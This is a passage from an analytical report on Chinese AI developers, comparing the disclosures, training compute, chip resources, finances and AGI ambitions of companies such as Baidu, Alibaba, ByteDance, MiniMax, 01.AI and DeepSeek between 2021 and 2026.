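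Zhipu's later accounts partly support the second claim. Its research spending in the first half of 2025 was about 45 per cent above the previous year's rate, and most of it went on computing. The listing had therefore not cut the company off from computing power. The accounts do not show which chips Zhipu was renting, or what it would have paid without the restrictions.

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. The company raised HK$4.17 billion at a valuation of about $7.1 billion, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026), and planned to spend 70 per cent of the money on developing models. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* notes that Zhipu was the first of the "six AI tigers", China's leading model start-ups, to list. MiniMax listed a day later.

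In a filing that March, Knowledge Atlas claimed that its models from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5 had consistently ranked first in the world among open models and first in China overall. It cited "international mainstream evaluations" without identifying them there, so the claim is weaker evidence than a named result such as HELM's. Investors were still enthusiastic. Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* implies a market value nearly 17 times that at the company's debut, although its 2025 loss was more than six times its revenue.

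By June 2026 Zhipu was planning a second listing, in Shanghai, to raise another 15 billion yuan, mainly for model development. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that the company had recently raised its prices because demand was strong and computing capacity was short. MiniMax, which was not added to the Entity List in January 2025, had also raised its prices, so the shortage was probably not due to the Entity List alone.

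## The internet companies: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had far more money than Zhipu, and they had hundreds of millions of users to test a chatbot on. In 2023 none of them published as full an account of a large model as the GLM-130B paper. Alibaba came closest, with a technical report and models that anyone could download. The other three launched chatbots and gave few or no figures for the models behind them, although Baidu had described its earlier models in detail.

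### Baidu's ERNIE 3.0

In *ERNIE 3.0*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported that the model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on 375 billion tokens using 384 Nvidia V100 chips. Like the GLM models, it was meant for both understanding and writing text. They described a shared network of 48 layers with two much smaller networks on top, one for each kind of task. A developer could adapt the model by retraining only one of the small networks, which took less computation than retraining the whole model.

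Baidu also trained the model on a knowledge graph, a database of more than 50 million facts. Each fact links two things by a relation, such as "the Yangtze flows through Wuhan". The software paired a fact with an encyclopaedia sentence about the same two things, then hid either the relation or some of the words in the sentence. The model had to predict the hidden part from the rest. Sun and colleagues hoped this would improve the model's memory for facts and its reasoning.

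The token counts in the paper add up to about 540 billion, more than the model used in training. Ordinary web pages supplied 58 per cent of them, and Baidu's own services, including its question-and-answer site and discussion forums, supplied about 8 per cent. The team repeated the material from Baidu's services seven times when training the comprehension network, so Baidu gained some advantage from having a search company's data. ERNIE learned mostly from ordinary text, although Baidu called it "knowledge enhanced". The knowledge graph supplied only about 0.1 per cent of the tokens, which the team repeated ten times.

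ERNIE 3.0 beat earlier models on 54 Chinese tasks, and its English version scored 90.6 per cent on SuperGLUE, above the human baseline of 89.8. Baidu got most of these results after fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on each task. Those results measure how well Baidu could adapt the model, not how well it would answer an unfamiliar question. The fairest comparison is with BAAI's CPM-2, which had 11 billion parameters. ERNIE 3.0 scored only 0.6 points higher on a multiple-choice reading test, but 5.6 points higher on primary-school arithmetic problems (75.0 per cent to 69.4).

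Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory then built a model 26 times as large as ERNIE 3.0. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) reports gains of more than four percentage points over the earlier model on two Chinese text classification tests.

### ERNIE Bot and the comparison with GPT-4

Baidu unveiled its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI announced GPT-4. According to Feng and Pan (2023), Robin Li spoke for half an hour with slides and recorded video, and only selected users could try the test version. They point out that Microsoft and Google had also avoided live demonstrations of their chatbots, so Baidu's use of recorded video did not in itself mean the product was weak.

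Ernie Bot's debut disappointed investors. Taylor (2023), in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*, reported that Baidu's market value fell by $3 billion. Zou (2023), in *Baidu's Share Price Tumbles As It Unveils AI-powered Ernie Bot*, complained that Baidu had given too little information about the model's parameters. By contrast, the paper Baidu had published on Titan fifteen months earlier included pages of results.

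Journalists soon tested the chatbot themselves. Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* found that it had a good command of Chinese but made factual errors and avoided political questions. The test was informal and unscored, but it revealed more about the chatbot's weaknesses than a recording that Baidu had chosen to show.

By the summer, Baidu had moved to version 3.5 of the underlying model. KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* credits this version with first place in "over ten authoritative international evaluations". This count means little without the names of the tests and the competing models' scores.

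On 17 October Li introduced ERNIE 4.0 and made a much larger claim, that it "is not inferior in any aspect to GPT-4" (Toh, *Baidu says its AI is in the same league as GPT-4*). His evidence was a set of on-stage demonstrations in which the chatbot produced a car commercial, solved mathematics problems and plotted a martial arts novel. Baidu did not publish a technical report with the model's size, training data or test results. Baidu had earlier claimed only to beat ChatGPT on some Chinese-language tasks (Pan, 2023, *Baidu says AI chatbot Ernie now matches OpenAI's GPT-4*), which was easier to believe and to check.

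ERNIE 4.0 was probably weaker than GPT-4 in English, which would be enough to refute the words "in any aspect". Toh reported that ERNIE 4.0 was less advanced in English than in Chinese, and English was GPT-4's strongest language. ERNIE 4.0 may have matched GPT-4 on some Chinese tasks, but neither the demonstrations nor Reuters' trial of the March version could establish whether it did.

### Alibaba's ten-trillion-parameter model

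Alibaba published a paper on its most heavily advertised model, and the paper is more modest than the publicity. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, set out to train an enormous model on few chips. They used 512 Nvidia V100s for about ten days. The model was a mixture of experts with 48 layers and 10,240 experts in each layer. Each expert consisted mainly of two grids of 1,024 by 9,984 numbers, which gives

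48 × 10,240 × 2 × 1,024 × 9,984 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹³

or ten trillion parameters. These would not fit in the memory of 512 chips, so the researchers trained the model in two stages:

1. All 48 layers used the same set of parameters, so the model had only about 210 billion different ones. Each training step took about 14 seconds.
2. The researchers gave every layer its own copy of those parameters and let the copies develop separately. Each step now took about 180 seconds, because the software had to move parameters between the chips and the computers' ordinary memory.

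The whole run had about 15,000 steps. If it lasted exactly ten days, roughly 11,100 steps were in the first stage and 3,900 in the second. M6-10T therefore had ten trillion distinct parameters for only about a quarter of its training steps.

The hardware also limits how much computation the run can have involved. Even if every chip had worked at its rated maximum without a pause, the total would have been

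512 × 864,000 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.5 × 10²² FLOP

which is 18 per cent of GPT-3's. Ding and Xiao estimate a tenth of that ceiling. On their figures, Alibaba's PLUG, an ordinary language model with 27 billion parameters, took more than six times as much compute as M6-10T. Alibaba had planned to train PLUG for 120 days but stopped after 35.

Lin and colleagues showed that M6-10T predicted text better than Alibaba's earlier one-trillion-parameter model after seeing the same number of examples, but they left open whether this would make it better at useful tasks. Their smaller experiment gave some reason for doubt, because a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained in two stages was barely better at predicting Wikipedia text than an ordinary M6 model a quarter of its size, and slightly worse at summarising news. M6-10T was an advance in fitting a large model onto few chips, but the paper does not show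 that it was one of the world's most capable models.

### Qwen and its technical report

Five of the twelve people who wrote the M6-10T paper, including Zhou Jingren, also worked on Qwen, Alibaba's next series. Qwen reversed the priorities of M6, with far fewer parameters and far more training. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, described models with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The largest trained on 3 trillion tokens, so its compute was about

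6 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP

or 80 per cent of GPT-3's. That is at least four times as much as M6-10T can have used, although M6-10T had about 700 times as many parameters.

The table shows what Bai and colleagues disclosed in their account of the first and longest stage of training.

| Subject | Given | Not given |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Parameters, layers and changes from Meta's LLaMA | – |
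| Amount of data | 2.2 to 3.0 trillion tokens, depending on the model | – |
| Content of data | Web pages, encyclopaedias, books and code, much of it in English and Chinese | Names of the sources and the share of each |
| Cleaning | Methods for removing duplicates and poor text | How much text each method removed |
| Training | Learning rates, batch sizes and sequence length | Type and number of chips, and how long they ran |

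An outsider could therefore calculate the compute but not the cost, and could not rebuild the data.

Qwen-14B beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 on all seven tests in the main comparison. It scored 66.3 per cent on MMLU, close to the 70-billion-parameter version's 69.8, and 72.1 on the Chinese exam C-Eval, well above that version's 50.1. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that Qwen-14B still lagged behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

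To keep test questions out of the training data, they removed any of the sample instructions and answers mixed into this stage that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test. They do not describe a similar check on the web pages, books and code, which made up a much larger body of text, so some test questions could still have been in the data.

Alibaba differed most from Baidu in releasing the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. Anyone who doubted the scores could rerun the tests or try the models on questions Alibaba had never seen. Alibaba continued to release models as they grew larger. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) presents open models with up to 72 billion parameters, the largest of which scored 84.2 per cent on MMLU.

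### Tencent's Hunyuan

Tencent announced its Hunyuan model on 7 September 2023 with two technical figures: more than 100 billion parameters and more than 2 trillion training tokens. If every parameter was active on every token, the training compute was at least

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or nearly four times GPT-3's. If Hunyuan was a mixture of experts, it could have been much less. Tencent released neither a technical paper nor the weights, so outsiders could not tell which estimate was right. It did say that it had tested Hunyuan in more than 50 of its own products. That is evidence that Tencent had found uses for the model, but not of how it compared with other companies' models.

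Tencent had used the name Hunyuan for earlier large models in 2022, including one that it advertised as having a trillion parameters. Ding and Xiao did not include any Tencent model in their sample, so the September launch could make Tencent seem to have started later than it did. Tencent became more open in November 2024, when it published the weights of Hunyuan-Large and a paper on how it trained the model.

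### ByteDance's large cluster and unnamed model

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, began public testing of its chatbot Doubao on 17 August 2023. KrASIA reports that Doubao could hold conversations, help with writing and teach languages, and that it ran on ByteDance's own Yunque model. ByteDance did not publish Yunque's size or training data. When the chatbot opened to everyone two weeks after testing began, the company did not reply to questions from BNN Bloomberg (2023).

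The best evidence of ByteDance's resources is *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, February 2024), a paper describing the software that ran its training clusters. By September 2023 the largest cluster for language models had more than 10,000 Nvidia Ampere chips, the generation that includes the A100, and ByteDance was building others with the newer Hopper chips.

The researchers measured training speed on 12,288 chips with a model of GPT-3's size. At that speed, the cluster could have processed GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens in 1.75 days. In 2022, Zhipu and Tsinghua needed about two months for the same amount of computation.

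Much of the work was keeping so many chips busy. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and every machine waits for the slowest one. Jiang and colleagues found that about 0.5 per cent of their machines were much slower than the rest, and removed them. They also had the chips exchange results while still calculating. On 12,288 chips, their system reached 55.2 per cent of the theoretical maximum speed, compared with 41.2 per cent for Nvidia's open-source training software. Some of the gain came from changes to the network's design, so the software does not account for all of the difference.

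ByteDance had also used the system for a real model, which Jiang and colleagues do not name. It had "hundreds of billions of parameters" and trained for several weeks on "multi-trillion tokens", while the software repaired and restarted the run more than 100 times. Taking 200 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens as a low reading of those phrases, and assuming a dense model, the compute would be

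6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or nearly eight times GPT-3's. This is only a rough estimate, and the model may or may not have been the one behind Doubao. Even so, ByteDance probably had one of the largest training runs in China at a time when outside researchers had hardly mentioned it.

The CSET and GovAI surveys neglected ByteDance largely because, up to the end of 2022, the company had little of what they looked for. In January 2024 its chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that the company had reacted too slowly and that its regular technical reviews had not discussed GPT until 2023. But ByteDance already had clusters for training computer-vision and recommendation models, so it could build a large language model quickly once it decided to. A list based on earlier language research would not have shown this capacity.

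### AGI as a stated goal

Leaders of the four companies spoke about AGI in different ways, but rarely as a research plan. Baidu's Robin Li said in May 2024 that he thought AGI was more than ten years away, although seven months earlier he had declared Baidu's own model equal to the best in the world. Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng, explained to shareholders in May 2023 why the company was in no hurry to launch a product. He said AI was an opportunity on the scale of electricity, but that bringing out the light bulb a month sooner would make little difference in the long run.

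Alibaba's leaders were more direct about AGI. Zhou had linked the company's large models to general AI before ChatGPT, and in February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that AGI was its main goal in AI. He was announcing heavy spending on cloud computing, which would also bring in revenue from customers who had no interest in AGI. At ByteDance, Jiang and colleagues gave a commercial reason for their work, writing that language models were "a high priority to shape the future of our products". In January 2025, the company started Seed Edge, a research programme for longer-term work on AGI.

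The technical papers are a better guide to the researchers' aims. Baidu's team wanted one model that could both understand and write text, while the M6-10T team wanted to train on few chips. Qwen's developers wanted good models that other developers could afford to run. These aims could all contribute to a more general system, but they would also make sense for a company with no interest in AGI. There is little public evidence that any of the four companies organised its research around AGI in 2023.

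### The rules on public services and the first approvals

China's central government restricted how the companies could offer chatbots to the Chinese public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful sources of training data and prevent content that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

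During an inspection, officials can require a provider to explain the sources, size and types of its training data. The Measures do not require the provider to publish any of this. Regulators could therefore learn a good deal about ERNIE 4.0 or Yunque that outside researchers could not.

The first approved services opened on 31 August. China Daily (2023) lists Baidu, ByteDance, four AI companies (Baichuan, SenseTime, Zhipu and MiniMax) and two research institutes. Alibaba and Tencent were not in this group, and Alibaba opened its chatbot to the public in mid-September. Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.8 per cent on news of its approval. Passing the review did not mean that a service's model was better than one still waiting for approval.

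Approval dates are a poor guide to when a model existed. ERNIE Bot and Doubao share an approval date, although by 31 August ERNIE Bot had been in testing for 24 weeks and Doubao for two. Alibaba began testing its chatbot in April and published the weights of Qwen-7B in early August, before the public could freely use the chatbot.

The Measures also exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could train a model for months and use it internally without appearing on a list of approvals. The first approvals therefore show only that each model existed by the approval date, and any earlier date has to come from papers, test versions or published weights.

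### The four companies compared

The table covers the main language model each company offered or described in 2023. ByteDance's parameter and data figures are for the unnamed model in the MegaScale paper.

| | Baidu: ERNIE 4.0 | Alibaba: Qwen-14B | Tencent: Hunyuan | ByteDance: Yunque or unnamed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Not published | 14 billion | More than 100 billion | "Hundreds of billions" |
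| Training data | Not published | 3 trillion tokens; types of text named | More than 2 trillion tokens | "Multi-trillion tokens" |
| Hardware | Not published | Not given in the account of training | Not published | Largest cluster had over 10,000 Nvidia Ampere chips |
| Weights | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Independent tests | Possible only through Baidu's services; Reuters had tried the March version | Possible for anyone who downloaded the model | Possible only through Tencent's services | Possible only through Doubao |

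Baidu had lost its early lead well before 2026. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025, under pressure from competitors, Baidu announced that ERNIE Bot would become free. In the same week, Alibaba confirmed that it was working with Apple on AI for iPhones in China. Baidu and Tencent both added DeepSeek's model to their products that month, which suggests that neither thought its own model was enough. Baidu gave up its closed approach and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025. At the start of 2026, Alibaba had the strongest position of the four among outside developers, with Qwen ahead of Meta's Llama in downloads, and ByteDance had China's most widely used chatbot. ByteDance's strength had been much harder to see in 2023 than Alibaba's, which was already visible to anyone who ran Alibaba's models.

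## The start-ups: MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Baichuan, 01.AI and DeepSeek

Unlike ByteDance, most start-ups depended on outside investors. Alibaba eventually bought stakes in MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Baichuan and 01.AI. DeepSeek got its money and chips from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and attracted much less attention in 2023 than the other four.

| Company | Founded | Founders | Backers | First model |
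|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | June 2021 | Yan Junjie and Yun Yeyi | miHoYo, IDG, Tencent, Alibaba | abab 1, April 2022 (internal) |
| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | Yang Zhilin and colleagues | HongShan, ZhenFund, Alibaba, Tencent | The model behind Kimi, October 2023 |
| Baichuan | April 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan and Ru Liyun | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi | Baichuan-7B, June 2023 |
| 01.AI | March 2023 | Kai-Fu Lee | Sinovation Ventures, Alibaba | Yi-6B and Yi-34B, November 2023 |
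| DeepSeek | May to July 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | High-Flyer | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 |

### MiniMax and its accounts

Yan Junjie had been a vice-president at SenseTime. According to MiniMax's draft listing document, filed in Hong Kong in late 2025, the company began research in January 2022 with just over ten researchers and a budget of about $80,000 for that month. By October it had trained three language models for use in its own products and launched an experimental chat service, which had about 100,000 users by the end of the year. MiniMax therefore had a working model months before ChatGPT came out, but Ding and Xiao's survey of large models did not include it.

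In the document, MiniMax describes its aim as AI that can perform "the full range of human intellectual tasks", which is close to the usual definition of AGI. Investors valued the company at $550 million in March 2022 and $1.6 billion in July 2023. Outsiders could learn such valuations at the time but had no financial accounts to compare them with.

The table shows what they were missing. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the financial chapter of the listing document. The 2025 revenue and loss come from MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the 2025 research spending comes from Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*.

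| Million US dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 79.0 |
| Research and development | 10.6 | 70.0 | 189.0 | 250 |
| Of which computing for training | 4.1 | 47.2 | 140.6 | – |
| Loss before tax | 73.7 | 269.2 | 465.2 | 1,871.6 |
| Loss without share-related items | 12.2 | 89.1 | 244.2 | – |

In July 2023 investors valued MiniMax at about 460 times the revenue it would earn that year. Zhipu spent about as much on research in 2023 as MiniMax did and had five times the revenue.

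The $47.2 million for training is the most useful figure for judging what MiniMax could do. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier for GLM-130B, it would have paid for about 33 million chip-hours, or 3,800 chips running all year. That is about 30 times what the final run of GLM-130B used. Much of the money would have gone on experiments and several different models, and the price may have been higher. Even so, MiniMax had clearly moved well beyond the scale of GPT-3 in 2023, though it published neither a large model's weights nor its training compute that year.

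Of MiniMax's $269.2 million loss in 2023, $176.8 million was not money the company spent. Accounting rules treated the investors' preferred shares as a debt, which grew as MiniMax became more valuable, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. The final row of the table excludes this amount and the cost of paying staff in shares.

MiniMax's user numbers in 2023 made its business look much stronger than it was. Its products averaged about 3.1 million users a month, but Talkie and Xingye, its apps for talking to AI characters, brought in only $758,000 and cost $3.6 million to run. MiniMax spent another $22 million on promotion. Most of its revenue that year came from businesses that used its models, including miHoYo, a games company that was also a shareholder.

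### Moonshot AI and Baichuan

Yang Zhilin, one of the developers of GLM, had also worked on two of China's early large models, Huawei's PanGu and BAAI's WuDao. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* adds that he earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and spent time at Google Brain and Meta AI. So although Moonshot was new, its founders were well known to anyone who followed the laboratories in CSET's and GovAI's surveys.

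Moonshot launched its chatbot, Kimi, in October 2023 and advertised that it could take in about 200,000 Chinese characters at once, enough for a long novel. InternLM could take in only about 2,000 tokens. Long inputs require a lot of computation because a standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons. The model must also keep information about every earlier token in memory. Moonshot did not publish Kimi's weights or explain how it handled the extra computation and memory use. A user could check the claim in part by hiding a fact in a long document and asking Kimi to find it, although finding one fact is easier than reasoning about the whole text.

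Yang saw long context as an important step towards AGI. By early 2024 Moonshot had raised Kimi's context limit to two million characters, according to *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer, 2024).

Wang Xiaochuan, who had founded the search engine Sogou, took a different approach at Baichuan and released models that other people could run. Baichuan-7B came out in June 2023, about two months after the company started, and a 13-billion-parameter model followed in July. Baichuan 2 was released in September. Its larger version had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly two-thirds of GPT-3's compute. Baichuan also released copies of its 7-billion-parameter model saved at intervals during training, which few companies in any country did, so that researchers could study how its abilities developed. Wang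 later proposed the ability to create a doctor as a standard for AGI, which fitted the company's growing interest in medicine.

### 01.AI and the Llama architecture

Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, founded 01.AI with the stated mission of making AGI "accessible and beneficial" to everyone. The company released Yi-34B in early November 2023, and MERICS reports that the model topped the international leaderboard for open models.

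About ten days later Eric Hartford, an American developer who adapts open models, wrote on Yi's download page that the model used the architecture of Meta's Llama with two components renamed. Both were normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a workable range. Llama calls them "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm", and Yi called them "ln1" and "ln2". Hartford asked 01.AI to restore the original names so that developers could use Yi with the large amount of software that looked for Llama's components by name.

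Chinese commentators soon went further and claimed that Yi, a celebrated Chinese model, was Llama under another name. 01.AI replied that its engineers had renamed the components for training experiments and neglected to change them back. It apologised for the confusion and agreed to restore the names. It also said that it had trained Yi from scratch, and that the architecture was only one part of the work, along with data, training methods and computing systems.

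An architecture specifies a network's layers, their sizes and the order of the calculations. Training adjusts the weights from random starting values, so two companies could train the same architecture on different text and end up with entirely different weights. Meta had described Llama's architecture in published papers, so anyone could build a network with the same design without having Llama's weights.

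The dimensions of the models also count against simple copying:

| Model | Layers | Width | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 33B | 60 | 6,656 | 32,000 |
| Code Llama 34B | 48 | 8,192 | 32,000 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 32,000 |
| Yi-34B | 60 | 7,168 | 64,000 |

The width determines the size of nearly every grid of weights, so the grids from these Llama models would not fit into Yi. Someone could in principle resize a grid and continue training from there, but that would probably leave similarities between the two sets of weights. Both sets were public, and nobody showed such similarities during the dispute. Training Yi on the reported 3.1 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the compute used to train GPT-3.

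The evidence therefore supports 01.AI's claim to have trained its own model. The reason for the name changes is less clear. Renaming only two components would have been a poor way to hide the architecture, since any experienced developer could recognise it from the code. But 01.AI had not made clear how closely Yi followed Llama, whereas Alibaba had done so for Qwen in a report two months earlier. The new names also made Yi's borrowed design look more original than it was.

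Chinese companies that used Llama's weights depended on Meta more than those that used only its architecture. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* notes that many Chinese models relied on Llama for their design, and that the United States was considering restrictions on open models. Under such restrictions, a company that fine-tuned Meta's weights would have lost access to improved versions, but one that had only followed the published design, as 01.AI apparently had, could have continued training its own models.

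### DeepSeek: what Liang Wenfeng said in May 2023

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, which trades using mathematical models. Liang founded it in 2015, and by 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan. In April 2023, High-Flyer announced that it would build large AI models. It named the new organisation DeepSeek in May and registered it as a company in July.

Liang explained the plan in an interview on 23 May with Waves, a publication of the Chinese business site 36Kr. In the English translation of the article, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), he says, "We're going to do AGI". He thought that large language models were probably a necessary step, and that models able to see would come next. He conjectured that human thought may itself be a process of putting language together, in which case human-like AGI might emerge from language models. Zhu Songchun of BIGAI believed almost the opposite,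 that language captures only part of thought.

Liang also made several specific statements that outsiders could later check:

- DeepSeek would do research and would not build applications on top of its models.
- It would share most of its training results publicly.
- It would try to reproduce GPT-4 and investigate how it worked.
- It would hire mainly for ability, with most core technical posts going to people who had graduated within the past two years.

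Liang acknowledged that he had no good commercial reason for the project. He said that copying a known model was cheap, but that research required many experiments and comparisons, which took more chips and better staff. High-Flyer would provide some of the money. Liang was talking to other possible funders but found that venture capitalists wanted a product, and a way to sell their shares, too soon. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* later reported that High-Flyer paid for everything and that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money.

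Liang's interview was better evidence of intent than most Chinese statements about general AI, because he said clearly that he meant human-level AI and described the research he would do to get there. He had also spent his own firm's money on the necessary equipment two years earlier. The interview could not show whether a team with little experience of language models would succeed.

### The 10,000 chips

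于 reported that High-Flyer had built two computing clusters. Firefly I had 1,100 chips and cost about 200 million yuan. Firefly II, on which the fund spent 1 billion yuan in 2021, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Tsinghua and Zhipu had trained GLM-130B on 768 A100s, but 于 repeated a common, mistaken belief that training a large model from scratch required at least 10,000, which shows how large High-Flyer's holding seemed at the time.

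In 2023 the number came from press reports. DeepSeek's own engineers confirmed it a year later in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which translates the second cluster's name slightly differently. The cluster had about 1,250 servers with eight A100s each, plus nearly 200 servers for storage. At the assumed 10 yuan per chip-hour, renting that many chips for a year would have cost about 876 million yuan, or 2.6 times what MiniMax spent on computing for training in 2023. DeepSeek did not need to rent the chips because its parent already owned them.

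An and colleagues also show that High-Flyer had not designed the cluster mainly for large language models. In 2021 its engineers expected to train networks with fewer than a billion parameters, which fit on one chip. They therefore chose the cheaper version of the A100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, and gave each group of eight chips a single network connection. Nvidia's standard server had nine network connections and much faster links between its chips.

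| | High-Flyer's server | Nvidia's standard server |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 220 | 263 |
| Relative price | 60% | 100% |
| Power for eight chips | 2.5 kW | 4.2 kW |

By also using far fewer network switches, High-Flyer reduced the estimated cost of the whole cluster to about half that of a standard one. For the small models of 2021 this was a good bargain. A language model with 67 billion parameters is different. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the model would take up

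(6.7 × 10¹⁰) × 16 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² bytes

or 27 of these 40-gigabyte chips, before counting any working memory. Slow links between the chips then matter much more. High-Flyer had left room in the servers for bridges that connect chips directly, and added them when it began training language models. An and colleagues also wrote software that moved data between chips while the chips were still calculating.

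High-Flyer bought a large, flexible stock of chips before the export controls of October 2022, and its engineers then adapted it. The design suited the smaller networks that most researchers were training in 2021. This history weakens the story that Liang foresaw ChatGPT and stockpiled chips for it, although he told 于 that GPT-3 had made the need for computing power clear in 2020. He also said a few chips would have been enough for trading, and he plainly wanted to do research beyond it.

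Besides its cluster of 10,000 A100s, DeepSeek was using H800s by the end of 2023. It trained its coding models on both chips. The H800 was a newer Nvidia chip, with slower links between chips, that American rules allowed Nvidia to sell in China until October 2023.

### The models of November 2023

DeepSeek released its first models, for writing computer code, on 2 November 2023. The largest had 33 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the models were built. Most earlier developers had trained on separate files of code, although a real program consists of many files that use one another. Guo and colleagues kept each project's files together and used software to place each file after the ones it relied on. Where two files relied on each other, the software started with the one that relied on the fewest files not yet placed.

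They also trained the models to fill gaps, as Tsinghua had done with GLM. For half of the files, the model saw the beginning and end and had to write the middle. In tests, doing this for every file made a small version of the model best at filling gaps but worst at continuing code from left to right, so they settled on half.

Source code made up 87 per cent of the 2 trillion training tokens, or about 1.74 trillion, but the cleaned collection was only 798 gigabytes, or some 270 billion tokens at about three bytes per token. The average file must therefore have been used six or seven times in training. Repeated text takes as much compute as new text, so the usual formula for training compute still applies and gives about 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest model.

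Guo and colleagues reported that, after further training on instructions, this model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on most of their coding tests and narrowed the gap with GPT-4. They removed training code that shared ten consecutive words with any of four public tests, though this would not catch a reworded solution. DeepSeek released the weights.

DeepSeek's general language model followed on 29 November. Analytics India Magazine gave its size as 67 billion parameters and its training data as 2 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, so its compute was about

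6 × (6.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP

or two and a half times GPT-3's. If 2,000 of High-Flyer's A100s had averaged half their measured speed, they could have finished the run in about six weeks. At the same rate, the full cluster could have trained every size of both model families in about two weeks. The published models therefore used a small part of the computing power that High-Flyer had, and left a great deal for experiments. They could not show an outsider how much of the rest DeepSeek was using.

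McKay, in *Chinese Startup DeepSeek Unveils Impressive New Open Source AI Models*, repeated the company's claim that the model beat Llama 2 70B in reasoning, coding, mathematics and Chinese, and called it a "qualitative" advance. The scores alone did not justify that word, but the comparison was unusually fair because Meta had trained a model of nearly the same size on the same number of tokens, 2 trillion. DeepSeek, then about six months old, had apparently got better results than Meta from the same amount of compute. This put it among the best developers of open models, but not at the frontier, because Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4.

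### Why so few people noticed

High-Flyer stood out for the number of chips it had before most people were paying attention to its models. According to 于, the Chinese business publication 财经十一人 (Caijing Eleven) found that no more than five Chinese companies had over 10,000 GPUs, and that High-Flyer was one of them, an odd name beside the large technology companies. The article in Waves explicitly connected High-Flyer with AGI.

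The CSET and GovAI surveys started from declarations, papers and released models, and their evidence ended before High-Flyer announced its plans in April 2023. But High-Flyer had owned its large cluster since 2021, and a search for unusual chip holdings could have found it.

DeepSeek also lacked the venture capital rounds, famous founders and early regulatory approval of chatbots that brought the other start-ups publicity. Even a business partner of Liang's doubted his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster. Fortune (2025) relays the partner's recollection: "We didn’t take him seriously." The partner had thought that only companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba could build one.

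DeepSeek was still overlooked after it had published good models. In June 2024 Triolo and Schaefer named seven start-ups at the centre of Chinese generative AI: Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot, 01.AI, StepFun and ModelBest. They described the group as companies with large investors and billion-dollar valuations, which suggests why they left out DeepSeek. The weights of DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model had been public for seven months by then, so the omission had more to do with how people judged start-ups than with secrecy on DeepSeek's part.

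### The five companies by 2026

01.AI stopped training the largest models in early 2025 and turned to business applications, including some built on DeepSeek's models. Baichuan concentrated on medicine. Both had been among the best-known Chinese developers of open models in 2023, but that prominence did not predict which companies would keep funding larger training runs.

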